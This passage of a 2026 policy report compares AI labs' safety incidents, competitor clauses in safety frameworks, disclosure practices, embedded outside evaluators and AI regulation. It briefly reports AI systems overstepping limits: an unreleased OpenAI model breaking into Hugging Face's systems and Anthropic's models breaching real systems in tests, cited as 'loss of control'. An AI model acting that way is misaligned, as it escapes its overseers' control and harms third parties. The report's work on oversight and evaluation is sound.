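| OpenAI | Staff reportedly wanted to warn police about a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | Banned the account but did not alert police; later apologised and changed its rules |
| OpenAI | An unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 | Strengthened monitoring and paused some training |
| Anthropic | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude in attacks on about 30 targets in 2025 | Banned the accounts, notified victims and published a report |
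| Google | A lawsuit alleges that Gemini drove a man to suicide in 2025 | Said Gemini had referred him to a crisis line many times |
| SpaceXAI | Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, including about 23,000 of children, by researchers' estimate | Blamed users, then restricted image editing on X; the separate Grok app still allowed it |
| Meta | Court filings allege that Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to romantic chatbots despite staff warnings | Called the account inaccurate and selective |
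| DeepSeek | An unprotected database exposed more than a million records, including users' chats | Secured the database but never replied to the researchers who found it |
| Mistral | Hackers stole 450 collections of its code and training data | Confirmed a breach but said user data was safe |

Anthropic also found that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Washington Post reports suggested that the US military may have used Claude in choosing targets for strikes that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 175 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. The best-known allegation against Moonshot is that it distilled American models, which would mainly harm its rivals.

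Counting incidents would not rank labs fairly on safety. OpenAI has around a billion users, so it would have more incidents than Mistral even if its product were safer. Stronger models can also do things that weaker ones can't, such as break into a well-defended company. Labs that monitor their systems find more problems, while a crime committed with an open-weight model on a private computer may never be traced to the model.

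How labs respond to harm is more informative. SpaceXAI first blamed users for the Grok images, then took 11 more days to announce incomplete restrictions. The scandal, in January 2026, did not stop SpaceXAI from winning business customers on Ramp later that year. Many of those customers must have either forgiven the failure or thought it had little to do with the coding tools they were buying. This fits Tsoy's argument that customers mainly reward the kinds of safety that affect them.

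OpenAI gave up more in August 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had critical hacking abilities. It paused training for deployment for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. GPT-6 Astra was still out by October, but OpenAI did slow down while Moonshot and others were close behind.

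### What the competitor clauses allow

A competitor clause lets a lab relax a safeguard because a rival has released a comparable system without one. The clearest example is in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it reads, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to meet four conditions:

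- Confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- Admit publicly that it is making an adjustment.
- Judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains some safeguards that Anthropic plans to maintain whatever its rivals do, and a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promises to stay in line with the stricter set only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI, by contrast, starts with its full requirements and can relax them if a rival is careless.

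Anthropic can also compare its models with competitors' when it decides whether a release is justified. Under the April version of the policy, Anthropic's board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to approve a release if that comparison played a major role in the decision.

| Lab | Framework | How rivals' behaviour can affect safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025; OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 | Can relax its requirements under four conditions |
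| Anthropic | July 2026 | Follows its strictest recommendations only if rivals do |
| Google | April 2026 | Reviewers judged that Google had in effect dropped its earlier promises to pause |
| Meta | April 2026 | Can review safeguards "as frontier risks and industry practices evolve" |
| SpaceXAI | August 2025 | Its limits trigger no particular safeguards, so there is little to relax |
| Mistral, DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | No published commitments to relax |

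### How one careless lab could affect the others

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a challenger releases a similar model that blocks only 20%. OpenAI's fourth condition would allow it to block a smaller share of requests, as long as the share stayed above 20% and OpenAI judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

A leader can more easily justify relaxing its safeguards once a challenger's model is available. If criminals already use that model for 100 successful attacks a year, the leader might reasonably decide that five more from its own model would make little difference. If three leaders each do this, there are 15 more attacks. The next lab to consider relaxing its safeguards then starts from 115 attacks, so another five seem even less significant. If the challenger released open weights, nobody could undo that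 release.

Supporters of these clauses argue that a lab achieves little by refusing requests that a rival's model will answer, because attackers will use the other model and the lab will lose customers. Anthropic makes a similar argument about pausing: if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. This argument is good when the rival's model is as capable and as easy to use, but weaker when the rival is months behind, because an attacker may need the leader's extra capability.

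Critics think the clauses encourage every lab to wait for another lab to be careful first. Fortune (2025) reported objections to OpenAI's clause as soon as the company introduced it. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which labs promised not to deploy a model with intolerable risks. According to the index's summary, that promise has no exception for cases where rivals are careless.

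An outsider can't tell from the policies alone whether a lab has used one of these clauses. OpenAI would have to announce it, but Anthropic could give rivals' behaviour a minor role in a decision without asking its board. In July 2026, Anthropic said the situation it feared most, in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

A lab can also respond to competition by changing its policy instead of invoking a clause in it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The person who led the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had also allowed Anthropic to revise its main commitments if other developers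 did not make similar ones. Anthropic therefore loosened its policy in response to competition before the feared situation had occurred.

### Position and other explanations

Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of position from the effects of the companies' other differences, but comparing labs in similar positions can at least show that other causes matter.

Meta and SpaceXAI both trail the leaders and belong to rich companies, but over the same half-year Meta's grade in the index rose from D to D+ while SpaceXAI's fell from D to F. Their market position and budgets don't explain this difference. Z.AI, which has a much smaller budget, also scored higher than SpaceXAI. Staffing is a more likely explanation, because a company can't run thorough tests without people who know how to design them. The index's reviewers found no evidence that SpaceXAI had a meaningful safety team.

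Founders' and executives' beliefs also affect how labs act on safety. Mistral's leaders often play down the risk of catastrophe, so they have little reason to spend money preventing one. Anthropic and OpenAI, both leading labs, made different choices about working with the Pentagon. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude, because it would not let the model be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and lost the contract. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal two days after Anthropic published its refusal, and added limits on domestic surveillance after a public backlash.

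A lab's country affects which precautions it takes. Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content, so DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba must mark their models' text, while the index found no such marking at Anthropic. But an American, a Chinese and a French company all received failing grades, so a lab's country does not guarantee good or bad practice.

A lab's risks also depend on its product. Grok's scandal happened because SpaceXAI had attached an image generator to a social network. Companies whose chatbots talk to millions of people about their private lives face lawsuits over suicides, while a lab that sells mostly to programmers is less exposed to such lawsuits. Labs that release weights give up controls that other labs keep, whatever they believe about safety.

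Safe Superintelligence is a challenger that made safety its purpose. Its founders decided not to sell anything until they had built a safe superintelligence. But it has published no research, and the index does not rate it, so there is no public evidence that it is more careful than the labs that sell products.

Google's record suggests that a lab's safety practices may not change with short-term shifts in its competitive position. Google ranked third on safety in July 2026, based on evidence from June, but seventh on capability in early September. Its safety team and procedures took years to build, so it would not lose them by falling a few months behind its rivals, and a challenger that caught up quickly would not automatically have similar ones.

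## What leaders and challengers disclose

Outsiders have to judge a lab's safety mostly from what it publishes, and labs differ widely in what they reveal. DeepSeek releases its models' weights and explains how it trained them, but publishes little about how people could misuse them. Anthropic keeps its weights and designs private but publishes reports on its models' risks, and it announced Claude Mythos Preview before the public could use it.

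### Four kinds of disclosure

A lab can disclose its research methods, its model weights, its risk tests and safety incidents, and the abilities of models it has not released. Each kind of disclosure has its own benefits and drawbacks, so a lab can become more open about one and more secretive about another.

| What the lab discloses | Effect on a leader | Effect on a challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods | Earns respect from researchers, but lets rivals skip experiments the leader paid for | Attracts staff and developers, and gives away less because the leaders probably know most of it |
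| Model weights | Costs it sales of its best product | Costs it few sales and can win users |
| Risk tests and incidents | Reassures large customers and governments, but can lead to lawsuits and bad press | May win a cautious customer, but the lab has to pay for the tests and may draw attention to those it skipped |
| Unreleased capabilities | Impresses investors, but shows rivals what is possible and may alarm governments | Gives customers and investors a reason to wait for the next model |

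Challengers often talk about their next model because their current one is not the best, as when Elon Musk predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody outside the company can check such a claim, so it is much weaker evidence than a test result.

Outsiders have occasionally tested unreleased models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, did so for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public details could appear in the public version.

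### Why a safe lab should want to publish

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that firms may reveal what they know even if no law requires it. Suppose five labs have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each can publish its score or stay silent, but can't publish a false one. Customers pay more for safer models and assume that a silent lab has the average score of all silent labs.

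Suppose five labs score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and customers know the scores but not which lab got which. If no lab publishes, customers assume that each one scored the average, 50, so the labs with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the lab with 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, so the lab with 30 publishes. Only the lab with 10 stays silent, and customers can infer that it has the lowest score.

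On this argument, competition alone would make labs publish their risk tests. It depends on several assumptions that often fail for AI.

Silence counts against a lab only if customers notice it and draw the right conclusion. If they assume any silent lab scores 50, the three weakest labs gain nothing by publishing, and the worst of them gets an average reputation. In a 2021 laboratory experiment by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, players often hid low numbers, and the people guessing those numbers guessed too high. Someone choosing a chatbot is probably even less likely to wonder about a missing system card.

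A small lab may also stay silent because publishing would cost more than it earns, not because its model is dangerous. Suppose each point on the safety scale is worth 0.1% of a lab's sales, and running and publishing the tests costs $5 million. A lab with $50 billion in sales earns $50 million for each point, so it profits from publishing even if its score is only slightly better than customers assume. A lab with $100 million in sales earns only $100,000 for each point. If it scores 90 and customers assume 50, publishing earns it $4 million, which is $1 million less than the tests cost.

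Customers also need results they can compare. Epoch AI reviewed the leaders' tests for biological risk in 2025 and found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Only these results could be easily compared between labs, because the labs published too little detail about the other tests to show what a score meant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting what each chemical or biological test measures, how the lab ran it and how the result affected the lab's decisions. If every lab followed it, a weak set of tests would be easier to spot.

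Finally, publishing a result can hurt the lab. A detailed account of how a model found a software flaw could help attackers, and an account of how the lab trained the model to find it could help rivals. Incidents can also become evidence in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lab that expects such lawsuits has a reason to keep its incident reports short, or not to look very hard for incidents. This pressure is stronger on leaders because they have more money to lose in court.

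### What the transparency index measures

The broadest comparison of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator a company satisfies. The indicators cover 15 areas, including training data, access to the model and monitoring after release.

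Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, each submitted a report on one of its main models. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, the researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. The table gives the scores of the labs discussed so far and of IBM, which came first.

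| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Model scored in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Granite 3.3 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Claude 4 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Gemini 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | o3 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Llama 4 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Qwen 3 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Mistral Medium 3 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | – | – | 14 | Grok 3 |

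The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time. But IBM gained 31 points under the harder rules while Meta lost 29, so companies' own choices mattered too. Meta had the highest score in 2023, but by 2025 it ranked last among the six companies scored in every edition. Stanford HAI notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

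The three leaders scored higher than the five challengers in the table, but IBM, which is far from the frontier, scored about twice as high as any of them. IBM sells mainly to large companies, whose lawyers may ask where the training data came from. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big American labs disclose enough to avoid embarrassingly low scores but have little reason to aim for high ones.

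A total score also doesn't show which kinds of disclosure a lab favors. DeepSeek's total was only three points below OpenAI's, but the lab received an F for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index. A lab can raise its transparency score by being open about its training methods without disclosing whether its model is dangerous. All the models in the table are also at least a year old, and Meta, for example, has since replaced its AI leadership and its main model.

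### What arrives on release day

A system card is most useful when the company publishes it with the model, because customers can read it before using the model and outsiders can object while the company can still change something. In 2025 both leaders and challengers sometimes released models before publishing this documentation. Google was late with its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers criticized the company because it had promised to publish such documents. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one about six weeks later.

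The difference between leaders and Chinese challengers is clearer in METR's testing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships with the companies. METR published its assessment of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. It tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement and published its reports on V3 and R1 six to seven weeks after those models came out. People who relied on METR's findings had some independent evidence about GPT-5 from the first day, but had to wait weeks for evidence about R1 while its weights were already spreading.

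The challengers' more recent releases vary in how much they disclose. Moonshot published hacking results for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met its release criteria, but this is less informative because Meta keeps some of the limits in its framework private. The safety index found larger gaps at SpaceXAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

Among the leaders, Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover its systems more broadly. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report about the risk that Claude could automate AI research. METR published its original review and then an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Readers could therefore see what the outside reviewer had asked about and how its opinion had changed.

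### Why DeepSeek explains its methods but not its risks

DeepSeek's technical reports have been unusually detailed, and a challenger has good reasons to publish that much detail. When a little-known company reports a strong result at a low cost, people may suspect that it copied a rival or hid some of its spending. A full description of the method lets others check whether the claim is plausible. It also helps the company hire researchers who want credit for their work, and helps developers adapt the model.

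DeepSeek can also be frank about its weaknesses when the market already knows about them. When it released V4 in April 2026, it said the model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. CAISI estimated a larger gap.

Challengers gain less from reporting on dangerous capabilities. These reports require specialists in subjects such as virology and hacking, and a finding that a model is dangerous is awkward for a lab that releases its weights. OpenAI can report that a model is good at hacking and describe the monitoring it has added, but DeepSeek has no way to monitor people who run its model on their own machines. Such a report from a Chinese lab would also give evidence to American officials who want to restrict Chinese models.

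This pattern has weakened but still holds for DeepSeek. The version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 included safety tests, but most measured bias or whether the model refused harmful requests, not how much it could help an expert attacker. Moonshot's hacking results are a stronger exception to the pattern, but they cover only one kind of danger, and they were favourable to Moonshot because its precautions had lowered the score.

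### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The company that writes a system card also decides what goes in it, which is a basic weakness. Outside evaluators can help, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that they often get limited access, information and time. Evaluators have also tended to test the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the labs.

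On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for its rivals.

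Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This lets readers learn about a redaction, and if METR objected to it, they can treat the company's silence as bad news, much as customers do in the economic argument.

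Other evaluators have fewer rights. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also had to compromise to reach its terms with METR. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

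### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. They cover METR, Apollo, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Arrangement | Team and length | Access | Publication |
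|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring data and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of past runs | Results on released models only; OpenAI can ask for redactions |

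Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement prevents it from publishing those results. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and promises to report which requests OpenAI refused.

Apollo faces a different restriction. If an employee tells its team about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents this right to explain its limits as essential to the agreement. Apollo has already used the right, complaining by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot to "one part of one model's training",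 according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that its work looked more like a contract than an independent assessment. thezvi welcomed the programme but pointed out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

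Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluator groups seemed able to interview OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

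Time also limits outside investigations. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a person's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo's four months are a large improvement.

### Could a challenger do the same?

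Meta and SpaceXAI could afford outside auditors or evaluators, and both have promised to use them. Both companies signed a voluntary White House accord alongside the leaders on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The evaluator's fee may not be a small lab's main obstacle to outside evaluation. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Commercial evaluators charge, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture. When Anthropic announced this arrangement, it said that money from a shared fund or a government would be better. Such a fund would make evaluators more independent and would help small labs most.

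The lab's own staff time could be a larger expense than the evaluator's. If six evaluators needed two full-time engineers to help them, the effect on OpenAI would be negligible, but Mirendil, which launched with 20 researchers and engineers, would lose a tenth of its technical staff to the work. METR also has few evaluators and would probably rather send them to the labs with the most capable models.

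A small lab could start with something cheaper, such as a review of a single report, like SecureBio's work for Anthropic. METR (2025) has also put a model safety framework into the public domain, covering testing, outside evaluators and what a report should contain, so a lab doesn't have to write its own from scratch. A lab that releases its weights gets some outside testing for free, as DeepSeek did, but those testers can't see how the model behaved during training or what happened when the lab's staff used it.

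Whether a challenger would gain from an outside evaluation depends on its customers. A bank or government choosing between Mistral and a Chinese model might value a favourable report from METR. Most businesses probably wouldn't, given that SpaceXAI kept winning business customers after the Grok image scandal. A lab with poor safety practices would also be paying for an evaluation that would expose them.

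An embedded evaluator would add the most information at a lab that publishes nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence. But that lab's value depends on keeping its ideas secret, and an evaluator might later work inside a rival.

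## Who bears the cost of AI regulation

Laws are starting to require some of the testing and publishing that labs used to do by choice. If every lab had to spend the same amount to comply, the burden would be heaviest for the smallest labs, and a leader could even profit. But the main American laws put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and many independent challengers earn less than that. A lab's products and home country predict its position on these rules better than whether it is a leader or a challenger.

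### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller lab's revenue. If a law made every lab spend $10 million a year on tests, lawyers and reports, a lab with $50 billion in sales would pay 0.02% of its revenue, while a lab with $100 million would pay 10%, which could be more than its profit. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, similarly says that big restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with the rules than small owners do.

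The real difference can be larger, because a law may require something the leaders already do. The leaders already had safety frameworks when American states began to require them, while Mistral and DeepSeek would have to create theirs from scratch. But some costs grow with a lab's size. A lab that releases ten models a year has to test more often than a lab that releases one, and a lab with a billion users will probably have more incidents to report.

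### How a rule can help a firm that has to obey it

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even when its own costs rise too. Suppose the $10 million rule applies to a leader and to a challenger with $100 million in sales and $6 million in profit. The challenger would lose $4 million a year, so it closes. If the leader wins half of the challenger's sales and keeps 40% of that money as profit, it gains $20 million, or $10 million after paying its own compliance costs.

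The leader profits only if it wins enough of those customers. If three leaders each picked up $15 million of the sales, each would gain $6 million but pay $10 million, a net loss of $4 million. Today the leaders mostly compete with one another, and small challengers have few sales to lose. A leader might still accept a small loss now to get rid of a company that could later become a serious rival.

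If small firms are exempt, however, the challenger pays nothing and stays open, so the leader wins no customers for its $10 million.

### Where the laws draw their lines

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has two thresholds. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or has started to. It is a "large frontier developer" if it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of parent and sister companies. According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the two groups have different duties:

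- Every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect safety staff who report dangers.
- Large frontier developers also have to publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their tests for catastrophic risks, and regularly report to the state on risks from models they use internally.

Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation.

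New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. The original bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The technology industry pressed for changes (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). An amendment then cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

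New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and large developers must share the running costs of a new oversight office (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act sets developers' duties mainly according to compute and has no revenue exemption like the American ones. Developers must document general-purpose models above 10²³ operations, and may face further duties for models above 10²⁵ because of "systemic risk", according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Open-source models can be exempt from some of the basic duties but not from those for systemic risk (European Commission's *General FAQ*). The lower threshold covers many small developers, and Epoch AI had identified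 at least 201 models above it by July 2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The EU's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness).

The table shows the estimated cost of renting chips for a training run at each compute threshold, based on the same October 2026 rental price and chip efficiency as the earlier training cost estimates.

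| Threshold | Cost of one run | Challengers above | Challengers below | Hard to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²³ operations | $0.3m | Nearly every lab with a current general-purpose model | Labs with no model on the market, such as Safe Superintelligence | – |
| EU, 10²⁵ operations | $31m | Meta, SpaceXAI | Mirendil's first model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 |
| California and New York, 10²⁶ operations | $308m | Probably Meta and SpaceXAI | Mirendil, probably Moonshot | Alibaba, Reflection |
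| California and New York, $500m in revenue | – | Meta, SpaceXAI, Alibaba | Mistral, Reflection, Mirendil | DeepSeek, Moonshot |

Meta and SpaceXAI are far above the revenue threshold because their parent companies' sales count. They also have plenty of compute. Using all their chips at the end of 2025, Meta could have done a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five days and SpaceXAI in about eight.

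Moonshot and DeepSeek each had run-rate revenue of about $1 billion in September 2026, so they could pass the revenue threshold in 2027. They would count as large frontier developers only if they had also passed the compute threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Kimi K3 has about 50 billion active parameters, so it would reach the EU's upper threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. It would need ten times as many to reach California's threshold, which is unlikely.

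Compute thresholds favour efficient challengers, but they can also exempt capable models such as Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly on the grounds that smaller models might be just as dangerous as expensive ones. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

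### What the labs did about American laws

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk, whose lab was then a young challenger, supported it. Anthropic was "ambivalent", as Amodei later put it, and objected to how few companies the bill exempted. SB 53 later exempted more.

Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead of separate state rules. When New York's governor signed a softened version of the RAISE Act, OpenAI expressed support for it but also called for a federal law.

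The labs disagree most about federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that, six months earlier, most of the industry had wanted to block all state regulation with no apparent federal replacement. Meta's political spending reflects its concern about a patchwork of state rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Public First, a political group that Anthropic funds, wants federal laws that leave states free to make their own, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026).

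### The EU's code and the Paris Call

The EU's code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act (Kroet, 2025), but Bertuzzi (2025) expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The European Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha as signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. None of the main Chinese labs is on the list.

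SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the safety chapter of the European Union's code. It called the copyright provisions "an over-reach" in a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. The company later got an F in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, so signing a safety code is weak evidence of careful practice.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a looser commitment to work towards a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). The companies that signed also agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

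Ten companies signed Macron's Paris Call, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere, Microsoft and Hugging Face, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did not. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Meta and SpaceXAI did sign the September White House accord, which calls for companies to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

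### Campaign spending

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of candidates.

The two networks that spent the most on AI policy are Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, and Public First, which wants stricter rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, and the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave it $12.5 million each in 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Anthropic gave Public First's policy arm $40 million on condition that none of it went towards elections, according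 to *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* (Hindustan Times). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC in the Public First network (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Their biggest contest was a June primary in New York, where Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Brockman then backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected. In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, many of them in safe seats,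 as did 10 of Public First's 17.

Meta put $65 million into super PACs for state elections but later got $25 million back (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). In California, Google, Meta and other technology interests provided at least 20% of the money given to outside groups in legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).

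Small labs can't match this spending. Anthropic's $40 million was about 0.1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but it would be two-thirds of Reflection's forecast annual revenue at the end of 2027. A small lab's best option may be to join richer allies, as Reflection and Mistral did in the open-weights dispute.

### Does a lab's position predict what it supports?

The table summarises these choices. A dash marks a cell left empty for want of a clear record.

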